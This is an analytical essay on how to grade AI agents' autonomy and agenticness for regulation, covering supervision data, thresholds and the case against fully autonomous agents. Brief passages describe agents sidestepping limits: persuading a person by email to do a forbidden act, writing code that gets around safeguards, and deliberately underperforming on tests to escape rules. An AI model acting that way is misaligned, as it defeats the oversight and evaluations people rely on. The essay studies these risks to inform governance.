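Shavit and colleagues grade independent execution, or how far a system can "reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision". The word "reliably" makes success part of the grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act without external direction or control. That control usually comes from people but can also come from another AI system.

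### From driving levels to agent levels

Numbered scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which sorts cars into six levels:

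| Level | SAE driving levels | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | A.0: the system acts only as its principal dictates |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | A.1: the system does one task alone, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Several functions work together, but the driver stays engaged | A.2: the system does a range of tasks, but the principal stays ready to take over |
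| 3 | The car does all the driving in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control | A.3: the system does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | The car does all the driving in specific conditions and needs no driver there | A.4: the system does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them |
| 5 | The car drives itself in all conditions | A.5: the system does all tasks without oversight or control |

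*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the driving levels depend on how restricted the environment is, who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues use a level 3 car as their example of independent execution. The driver has to take over when a level 3 car can't handle a situation, whereas a level 4 car has to deal with it itself, perhaps by pulling over.

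The levels work less well for agents in general than for driving. Driving is a single job, so "all the driving" has a fairly clear meaning, but an office assistant has no fixed list of tasks. A welding robot could be rated A.1 because it does one task, or A.4 because it does everything its owner asks as long as it stays in the factory. Counting tasks also brings in generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade separately.

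Their own grades show the difficulty. They put AlphaGo at A.3 because people have to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. But AlphaGo chooses every move itself, and almost any system needs someone to switch it on. A.4, the grade they give a Waymo car, would fit the definition better.

### Whether autonomy is one thing

Chan and colleagues do not use autonomy as a dimension because they think the word combines things that are better kept separate. They give the example of a factory robot, which is autonomous by the robotics definition they quote but, in their view, has no agency.

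The factory robot example shows that running unattended is not enough to make a system agentic. Engineers chose the robot's movements, which is a better reason not to call it agentic than the stated one, that its effects stay within the factory. A coding agent in a sealed test environment is confined too, and it still plans and chooses its own methods.

Chan and colleagues also quote Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a robot that repeats programmed movements has almost no autonomy. The same robot therefore gets opposite grades under the two definitions. This supports Chan and colleagues' complaint about the word "autonomy" better than the point they use the robot to make.

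Chan and colleagues' four characteristics leave out autonomy, which creates a gap. Suppose two coding agents both act without asking for approval. An engineer watches the first and can stop it within seconds, while nobody checks the second until Monday. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, both have equally direct impact as long as the engineer doesn't intervene. An older scale that Cihon and colleagues reproduce separates such cases by whether a human must approve each action, can veto it, or only hears about it afterwards. A regulator who uses the four characteristics should add supervision as a fifth.

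### Capability, permission and use

What a system could do unsupervised, what its deployment permits and how much supervision it actually receives can all differ for the same model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes it possible to compare the three for Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

- **Capability:** METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.
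- **Permission:** when Anthropic did the study, the default settings required users to approve each action, though they could turn this off.
- **Use:** only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison with METR is weak evidence for this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a human would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic also offers the somewhat better evidence that the longest turns grew steadily over several months and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that something besides capability was limiting their length.

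The independent execution grade measures capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels mix capability with permission, since they describe both what the system "can" do and when the principal "must" stay engaged. Neither grade shows whether anyone is supervising a particular agent, so a regulator who wants to know that needs data on how the agent is used.

### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by how far its developer designed it to work without its user. They argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's capability. For example, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it processes large numbers of sums without supervision.

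To show this, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only the user's role. In each case, the user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
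| L2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the user can edit or take over any part of it |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can comment or pause it but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential decision confirmed |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

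The level names can be misread. An L4 user does not approve every action, since an agent that had to ask each time would be at a much lower level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these levels with an earlier scale by Morris and others, in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and advises a human who leads. At Feng's L3, the human is the consultant and the agent leads, so a contract that required "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either arrangement.

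The ARC framework uses Feng's levels to classify the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The certificate would apply only to that combination of model, tools and environment, so adding a tool for editing databases would require a renewal.

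They also criticise safety policies that set thresholds according to whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. An L4 agent that fails to earn its own money only because it needs a user to click "approve" is about as risky as an L5 agent that succeeds, but these policies would treat the L5 agent as riskier.

Their proposed "assisted evaluation" does not fit their definition of autonomy. The evaluator first runs the agent alone, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent passes a success threshold. An agent that passes alone gets L5, and one that needs constant help gets L1. The test therefore measures capability, although they say autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An incompetent agent with no way to contact its user is L5 by their definition but would get a lower level from the test. To issue a certificate, the evaluator should instead check what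 the agent does when a user is available and whether it can proceed without one.

### How much supervision agents receive

A February 2026 Anthropic study analysed millions of interactions. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may reflect an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

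Experience changed how people supervised the agent:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users give fewer approvals but interrupt more often, so the two measures suggest opposite conclusions about how much they supervise. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer checking each step and instead watching for problems. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support it. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is preventing a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so.

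The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is a useful form of supervision if the agent asks at the right moments, but Anthropic did not establish that it does.

The study also covered other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their tool calls, such as running code or sending a message, seemed to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. These figures are upper limits, because Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the calls, sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

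Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a human to approve every action an agent takes, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules based on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits from lighter approval rules because it sells an agent, Claude Code, but its later figures give the argument some support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports that auto mode, which lets the agent continue without constant prompts, did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

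The new default on several of Anthropic's plans shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. The same model could receive far less step-by-step supervision in September than in July because the company changed a setting.

There is little comparable evidence from other companies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, and on 20 detailed case studies. According to Anthropic's summary, it found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by humans. Outsiders can rarely check this for a particular product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information on widely used agents and found none for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

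### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues tried to grade agents without running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during the test. They read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. They measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree.

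| Attribute | What counts as higher autonomy | Applications scored higher (of 10) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach the internet and the machine it runs on | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Nothing limits how long agents can interact | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents never consult the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | The system keeps no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

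Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but agreement on actions was poor. Developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen, so its settings do not show everything an agent can do.

The method works best for finding out what a deployment permits. For example, AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent always, never or only sometimes waits for human input. Even with "always", a developer can let the agent continue if nobody replies in time. The code does not show whether the user pays attention. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools. Their three-level score cannot settle this question.

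Two of the five attributes, actions and environment, concern what the agent can affect rather than who supervises it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would count them under efficacy. Combining all five into one autonomy score would repeat the mistake that Chan and colleagues warn about. The separate scores are useful, however. For example, they showed that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so a regulator might achieve a lot by persuading a few framework developers to choose safer defaults.

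### An unreliable agent with a bank account

Suppose a small business gives an agent its bank credentials, tells it to pay the bills and assigns nobody to supervise it, and the agent sends 40% of payments to the wrong account. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. They wrote that this was why technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things on their own.

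This agent scores low on Shavit and colleagues' independent execution because it does not reliably achieve its goal. It scores high on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact because no human intervenes between its decision and the transfer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade depends on what "able to perform all tasks" means. If it means performing them correctly, the agent ranks low, but if it only means performing them without human intervention, the agent could be A.5.

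Shavit and colleagues' answer is the right one for deciding whether to delegate. From it, the business can conclude that it should not use this agent, and an economist can conclude that the agent will not replace many bookkeepers. But it would be a bad trigger for safety rules. If a regulator required spending caps only for agents that scored high on independent execution, this agent would be exempt because it performs poorly. Directness is the better trigger for caps and approval requirements, including any duty of human oversight like the one in the EU AI Act.

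A court deciding who should pay needs both grades. The directness grade shows that nobody was in a position to catch the errors, and the reliability grade helps show whether it was reasonable to give the agent the credentials.

Reliability still affects the amount of harm, but a more reliable agent can cause more harm in total because people give more work to systems they trust. If each payment is $200, the unreliable agent misdirects $8,000 in 100 payments, while one that is right 99% of the time misdirects $200. If the business then lets the better agent make 10,000 payments, that agent will misdirect $20,000. A regulator who sees reliability improve should therefore also check how much more work people are delegating.

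### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". At the lowest level of their five-level scale, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

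They argue that each step up this scale transfers control from people to the system. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block certain actions, such as contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may get around a safeguard in a way its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and found that many risks grow with autonomy. Some benefits grow too, but they found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, so they favour systems that leave people some control.

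They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking different warning systems against each other. This is good evidence for independent checks, but weaker evidence for human approval in general, because a user approving an agent's request may have only the agent's own description of what it is about to do.

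The argument's main weakness is its definition of full autonomy. On the five-level scale, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, even if an engineer approves each run. That would include most current coding agents and probably most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so it must use a stricter definition. The scale could also place the bank agent below the top level, even though nobody supervises it, if the agent uses only a ready-made payment tool and writes no code.

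The words "beyond predefined constraints" help the argument by excluding agents whose limits hold. On that reading, the argument is strong but supports a much narrower prohibition. In practice, it implies that developers should not let an agent run code unless something outside the agent enforces its limits.

Others accept most of the argument but allow exceptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and developers have robustly aligned it with what people want. Feng and colleagues think an L5 agent may be justified in a closed environment, or where users would make the result worse because the information is too complex for them to follow. The exception for closed environments depends on the environment staying closed, which it did not in the Hugging Face breach. The exception for complex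 information is risky because people who cannot follow the work also have trouble telling when to switch the agent off.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) interprets the objection to full autonomy as an objection to agents that set or change their own objectives. It argues that an agent facing a hard choice between competing values may need to adjust its objectives, but only within limits, so it does not need full autonomy. The paper concedes that the difference between limited adjustment and full autonomy may be very small, and that allowing such adjustment may not be worth the risk. It also suggests that some choices between values should remain with humans even if agents become able to make them.

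Mitchell and colleagues argue that humans should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. Some people want full autonomy for the sake of AGI, which they hope could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but nothing in their argument shows that these benefits depend on giving up human control.

Anthropic's data complicates the claim that risk rises with autonomy. Its study used Claude to rate almost a million tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Across different tasks, high autonomy does not imply high risk. But Mitchell and colleagues can reply that we should compare the same task under more and less supervision,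 and moving the chemicals would surely be more dangerous if nobody were directing the agent.

### Grading the four test systems

| System | Independent execution | Autonomy level | User's role on Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | High for ranking pages, low for the research a user wants done | A.1 | Operator (L1) |
| Factory robot | High while parts arrive as expected | A.4 within the factory, or A.1 if tasks are counted | Approver (L4) if it stops and calls a worker when it jams |
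| Rent-setting algorithm | High for calculating prices | A.3 if landlords decide, A.4 if they accept prices automatically | Approver (L4), or close to observer (L5) with automatic acceptance |
| Coding agent | High on short tasks, lower on long ones | A.3, by analogy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | L1 or L2 if it asks before every action, L4 if it asks only when blocked |

A measure of independent execution needs a stated goal. The search engine, for example, ranks pages without help, but ranking pages is a small part of what its user is trying to do. Shavit and colleagues avoid calling it highly agentic only because it scores low on their other dimensions.

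More supervision by landlords would lower the rent-setting algorithm's autonomy grade but might not help tenants, since landlords benefit from higher rents. None of the three scales records whether the supervisor has a reason to prevent the harm.

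## Combining the grades, and whether higher grades mean more harm

After grading a system on every dimension, a regulator still has to decide what to do with the results. The table lists the grades of the four test systems. The four characteristics from underspecification to long-term planning come from Chan and colleagues, environmental complexity and independent execution from Shavit and colleagues, and the numbered dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

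| Dimension | Search engine | Factory robot | Rent-setting algorithm | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Very low | Medium | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | High within the factory | Low if landlords review prices, high if they accept them automatically | High |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | Low | Low or medium | Medium to high |
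| Environmental complexity | Low to medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Independent execution | High for ranking pages | High while parts arrive as expected | High for calculating prices | High on short tasks |
| Autonomy | A.1 | A.4 within the factory | A.3 or A.4 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 | E.3 or E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.1 or GC.2 | GC.2 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.1 | G.1 | G.3 |

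The coding agent ranks highest, or ties for highest, on each of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, so by their definition it is the most agentic system in the table. The other three are harder to rank. The factory robot acts more directly than rent-setting software whose prices landlords review, but the software has more freedom in how it reaches its goal.

Adding up the numbered grades does not help to predict harm. The robot that welds car doors and the rent-setting algorithm each total 9 or 10, but tenants allege that the algorithm helped to raise rents across whole cities.

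### Which profiles can be ranked

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published agentic profiles of four real systems. They do not add up the grades in each profile, but the totals show what would happen if a regulator did.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total | Total with generality tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
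| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 19 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 18 |

ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 because a person has to start each task and check the answers. It gets GC.3 because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, although it lacks the reasoning to break the hardest ones into steps. Waymo gets GC.4 because it has to balance safety, speed and passenger comfort as traffic changes, and G.2 because it handles the related tasks that driving involves.

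One system clearly outranks another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this test, Claude outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo outranks AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no clear order:

- AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but lower on everything else.
- Waymo is higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality.
- Waymo is higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, equal on goal complexity and lower on generality.

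Adding up the grades ranks all four systems, but it assumes that one level of generality counts as much as one level of autonomy. If generality counts *w* times as much as each of the other dimensions, Claude scores 10 + 3*w* and Waymo scores 12 + 2*w*. They tie when *w* is 2, and Claude leads above that. ChatGPT-3.5 overtakes Waymo when *w* is more than 5. AlphaGo can overtake ChatGPT-3.5 if autonomy counts more than four times as much as the other dimensions. No set of positive weights can reverse the three clear rankings.

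Small disagreements about a grade can also remove a clear ranking. If AlphaGo's autonomy grade rose to A.4, which fits it better, Claude would no longer outrank it.

### Why the grades do not add up

The levels are ordinal, meaning they show order but not the distance between one level and the next. Similarly, knowing that one runner finished second and another third does not show whether they were a second or an hour apart.

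Because only the order of the numbers matters, a regulator could replace them with any others that keep the same order. Suppose the regulator thinks the step from closely related tasks to several different domains is unusually large, and numbers the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Claude's total then rises to 15, overtaking Waymo's, which stays at 14, even though neither system has changed.

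The dimensions also overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect advanced reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity, so adding the grades would count that improvement twice.

Their charts can lead readers to make a similar mistake. Each profile appears as a four-sided shape, and readers will naturally compare the areas, but the area depends on which axes are opposite each other. On four evenly spaced axes, it is found by adding the grades on each pair of opposite axes, multiplying the two sums, and halving the result. AlphaGo's area is 5 if autonomy is opposite goal complexity, but 6 if autonomy is opposite efficacy.

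Totals would be easier to justify if someone had tested them against outcomes. Car insurers can combine a driver's age, mileage and record because they know how often similar drivers make claims. A regulator with thousands of incident reports, each matched to the system's grades and usage, could estimate weights for the grades in the same way. Those weights would apply only to the kinds of harm in the reports, so weights based on financial losses might be useless for predicting privacy harms.

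### Rules that need only the order

A rule can set a minimum grade on one dimension, or on several at once, without treating the levels as quantities. The choice of rule makes a large difference to which systems it covers:

| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy of E.4 or more | No | No | No | Yes |
| Generality of G.3 or more | No | Yes | Yes | No |
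| Autonomy of A.3 or more and efficacy of E.3 or more | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The combined rule is the most useful of the three for deciding which systems need an independent way to stop them. It leaves out AlphaGo, which acts alone but affects only a game, and ChatGPT-3.5, which depends on a person to use its answers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise attach duties to separate grades. They suggest periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. At GC.1, a developer can check a document summariser by comparing its summaries with human-written ones. More complex goals may require tools that help people evaluate work they cannot easily judge, or tools that examine the model's internal reasoning.

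If a rule covers a system only when it meets *all* of several conditions, a firm can avoid the rule by falling short on one, and it will lower whichever grade is cheapest to lower. A rule that applies when a system meets *any* of the conditions is harder to avoid but covers more harmless systems.

### A threshold of agency

Chan and colleagues suggest a threshold of agency that would keep highly agentic systems out of sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. They note that researchers in algorithmic fairness have already called some uses off-limits, such as predicting criminality with deep learning.

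Setting a single threshold for agenticness requires a single scale, but "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" gives no rule for combining its four characteristics into one. Sector regulators could avoid this problem by limiting one characteristic at a time. For example, a health regulator could forbid systems from changing a drug dose without a clinician's approval, which limits only the directness of their impact.

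Someone would also have to assign the grades. The developer knows the model best but benefits from a low grade. Chan and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal by Tutt for an agency that would examine each algorithm before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Auditors usually study systems already in use, so this agency would have to rely more on small experiments and simulations. Chan and colleagues warn that if such a study finds no harm, the system is not necessarily safe.

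The threshold has to apply to deployed systems. If the regulator graded only the model, a hospital could buy one that passed and connect it to drug pumps. If the regulator instead graded every model by the most agentic product anyone could build from it, a hospital might be unable to use a general-purpose model even to summarise notes.

### New tools and ways around the threshold

When an agent gains a new tool, its old grade may no longer apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. Regular reviews are not enough on their own, because an agent that gains access to payments the day after an annual review could have the wrong grade for almost a year. A change like that should also trigger a review.

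*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, offers a good way to decide which changes to an agent matter. Its risk framework, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, focuses on what an agent can do instead of which tools it has, because many tools do the same job and one tool can allow many actions. For example, a single connection to the code-sharing site GitHub can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. By this reasoning, replacing one web search service with another would not require a new grade, but gaining permission to commit code would.

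A firm that wanted to stay under a threshold would have several options:

- It could split one agent into a planner that cannot act and an executor that cannot plan, each with a lower grade than the original.
- It could submit the product with its most powerful tools switched off and let customers turn them on later.
- If the grade depended on success, as independent execution does, it could make the agent perform badly in the test.

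The regulator can deal with splitting by grading all the cooperating parts as one system. It can deal with disabled tools by including everything a customer can turn on. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. An agent could also get around a limit without its firm intending it. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send emails and uses one to persuade someone to do something the agent itself is forbidden to do.

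A threshold could exclude the wrong systems even if grades are assigned honestly. Chan and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have used reinforcement learning to control cooling in data centres. Such a controller acts directly and finds its own methods, so a strict threshold in the energy sector might keep a similar controller out of a power station, whatever its safety record. A threshold high enough to admit the controller would probably admit the rent-setting algorithm too, and housing is not on their list of sectors.

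### Would different people give the same grades?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their grades themselves and gave a paragraph of reasons for each system. Nobody seems to have published a test in which several people independently graded the same systems on these scales.

The closest evidence comes from studies of related questions. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, had to decide which of about 1,300 papers tested AI agents. They defined an agent by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions but did not use the levels, because they needed only a yes-or-no answer.

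Two of the researchers then labelled each of 54 papers on other criteria. Rystrøm and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.48 for whether a paper measured fairness to 0.73 for whether its tasks were realistic, even though the group had refined its definitions over several rounds. Cihon and colleagues, who scored agents from their code, got only 0.30 on a similar statistic for the actions an agent could take.

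None of these figures measures agreement on agentic profiles. But a six-level scale gives raters more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question does, and an error of one level can decide whether a rule applies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet only just meets both minimums of the rule that requires A.3 and E.3. If each grade independently had a 20% chance of being one level too low, the rule would fail to cover Claude 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²).

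Graders outside the company would often lack the facts as well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for more than half of its safety-related entries.

A good test would be to have perhaps ten people grade 30 products from the same documents, then grade them again after using each one. If they agreed much more the second time, the main problem would be missing information; otherwise, the definitions of the levels would need work.

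### Other attempts to apply grades

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global registry of agents that would run on a blockchain. It describes agents by their autonomy, decision-making complexity, adaptability and potential impact, and sorts them into four risk tiers. However, it illustrates the tiers mostly by field of use, with medical diagnosis as high risk, customer service as moderate and personal assistants as minimal. A personal assistant with its owner's bank password would rank high on autonomy and could do serious damage, yet its field of use would put it in the lowest tier.

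GovTech's framework, which shares the abbreviation ARC with the separate TrustX framework, avoids grading agenticness. Khoo and colleagues discuss a proposal by Engin and Hand to track agents on three dimensions and add controls when an agent crosses a threshold. They find the idea appealing but hard to put into practice, because an organisation would have to measure the dimensions accurately and set the thresholds well.

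Their own method starts with a list of 13 capabilities, such as running code, making business transactions and publishing official statements. Each capability brings risks from a shared register, alongside risks that come from the agent's components and design. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and has to add controls only for risks that reach its minimum on both. Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical products:

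| | Researcher, which compiles reports from the web | Vibe Coder, which builds web apps from plain-language requests |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Risks that could apply | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |

Vibe Coder ends up with two and a half times as many risks to control, partly because its company chose a lower minimum for likelihood. The final counts therefore do not measure how much riskier one product is than the other.

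Requiring a minimum on both scores also exempts rare disasters from controls. Under Researcher's minimums, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no controls, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. A company may accept that for a research assistant, but a regulator of power stations should not.

Capabilities have a practical advantage over grades because a developer can answer "can this agent make payments?" more reliably than "is this agent GC.3 or GC.4?" However, the answer is "yes" for both an agent with a £10 spending limit and one with no limit, so the impact score has to capture the difference. Khoo and colleagues also claim that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. That holds if one system has everything another has and more, but not for a simple count of capabilities, since an agent that can only make payments may be more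 dangerous than one that can search, translate and draw.

### The argument that more agency brings more harm

In their general argument, Chan and colleagues say that organisations have good reasons to hand more decisions, and eventually more important ones, to more agentic systems. Such systems need less human labour, and they may find better solutions because their designers have not restricted them to methods they already know. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which seemed confusing at the time. As organisations delegate more, harms that are too small to notice in any single decision can build up across a society.

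Delegation on this scale could also weaken collective self-governance, which Chan and colleagues define as a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself. A government might openly hand over a function such as tax policy, or many separate groups might each delegate a little more, with none finding the shared risk large enough to change its plans. Chan and colleagues, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, add that people's consent means little unless they understand why those in power make their decisions. A system that follows a long plan may be unable to meet this requirement even if someone can explain each step.

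Power could also concentrate among the "coding elite", the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade's term for a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors. Chan and colleagues argue that scaling up a model is one of the main ways to make it more agentic, and that large companies already produce most large-scale results. More agentic systems would let those companies' software do work it cannot yet do, such as running a business.

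Power moves to the companies if they can control their systems, but everyone, including the companies, loses power if they cannot. Better methods of control would therefore reduce the second danger but might worsen the first.

The first step of the argument has some support from Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. The later steps are forecasts, and Chan and colleagues say that handing over power is not inevitable. Some critics object that predictions like these make the technology seem unstoppable, which weakens the case for regulating it. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while studying how to reduce the harm if the campaign fails.

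If the argument is right, grades for individual systems will leave out much of the danger. A thousand offices that each adopt a moderately agentic system could together lose more control than one office with a highly agentic system. A regulator concerned about collective disempowerment would need to know both how agentic each system is and what share of a sector's decisions people have delegated to AI.

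### Comparing the same model with and without tools

The best way to test whether agenticness causes harm is to hold the model constant and change what surrounds it. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies, including *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, as showing that agents built on language models are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models alone, but do not report how large the difference was.

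If the finding is sound, a developer cannot assume that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat will also refuse it when it controls a web browser. Refusals may not carry over because developers did much of the safety training on conversations. The finding supports grading the deployed system instead of the model.

Adding a browser gives a model more direct effects, a more complex environment and more methods to choose from, all at once. If harm then increases, the increase does not show which dimension is responsible. Researchers could separate the dimensions by building eight versions of one agent, one for each combination of having or lacking tools, memory and human approval, and giving them all the same tasks. They would also need to record how often each version succeeded, because an agent that fails at everything will look safe.

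A model's effect can also change without its grades changing. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at roughly human length and speed, but none of the three frameworks would clearly give the restricted version a lower grade.

### Serious harm from systems with low grades

Chan and colleagues concede that a system does not have to be very agentic to cause harm. Their examples from earlier research include unfair hiring algorithms and losses of privacy. They also cite work by Raji and others arguing that many deployed AI systems do not work, sometimes because their task is impossible, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. A false accusation from such a system is just as damaging if the system has a low grade, and a more competent system still could not do the task.

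Some of the clearest cases come from government. Rystrøm and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, both of which involved false accusations of fraud. According to the research they review, such failures often come from focusing on the decision and neglecting the steps before and after it. None of the three frameworks grades whether someone checks the records before the decision or whether a person can appeal afterwards.

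Chan and colleagues can accept all this because they do not claim that agency is necessary for harm. They describe their work as continuing research on automated decision-making, and they expect more agentic systems to cause the same harms. But this limits how regulators can use the grades. A regulator who checked only systems with high grades would have missed the benefits cases, and might miss the rent-setting algorithm too.

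A high grade does not guarantee harm either. Waymo has the highest total of the four published profiles, but its cars add to the harm on the roads only if they cause more of it than the human drivers they replace. A regulator should make the same comparison for an agent that takes over a task from overworked staff.

### When agenticness makes a system more reliable

Shavit and colleagues list better and more reliable output among the benefits of agenticness. A model that can browse the web, read the results and revise its search may answer more accurately than one that relies on its training, especially about recent events. An assistant that asks its user a question at the right moment may also make fewer mistakes. These examples are plausible, but Shavit and colleagues give no measurements and say the benefits depend on developers designing the systems safely. They do not claim that either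 the benefits or the risks are clearly greater.

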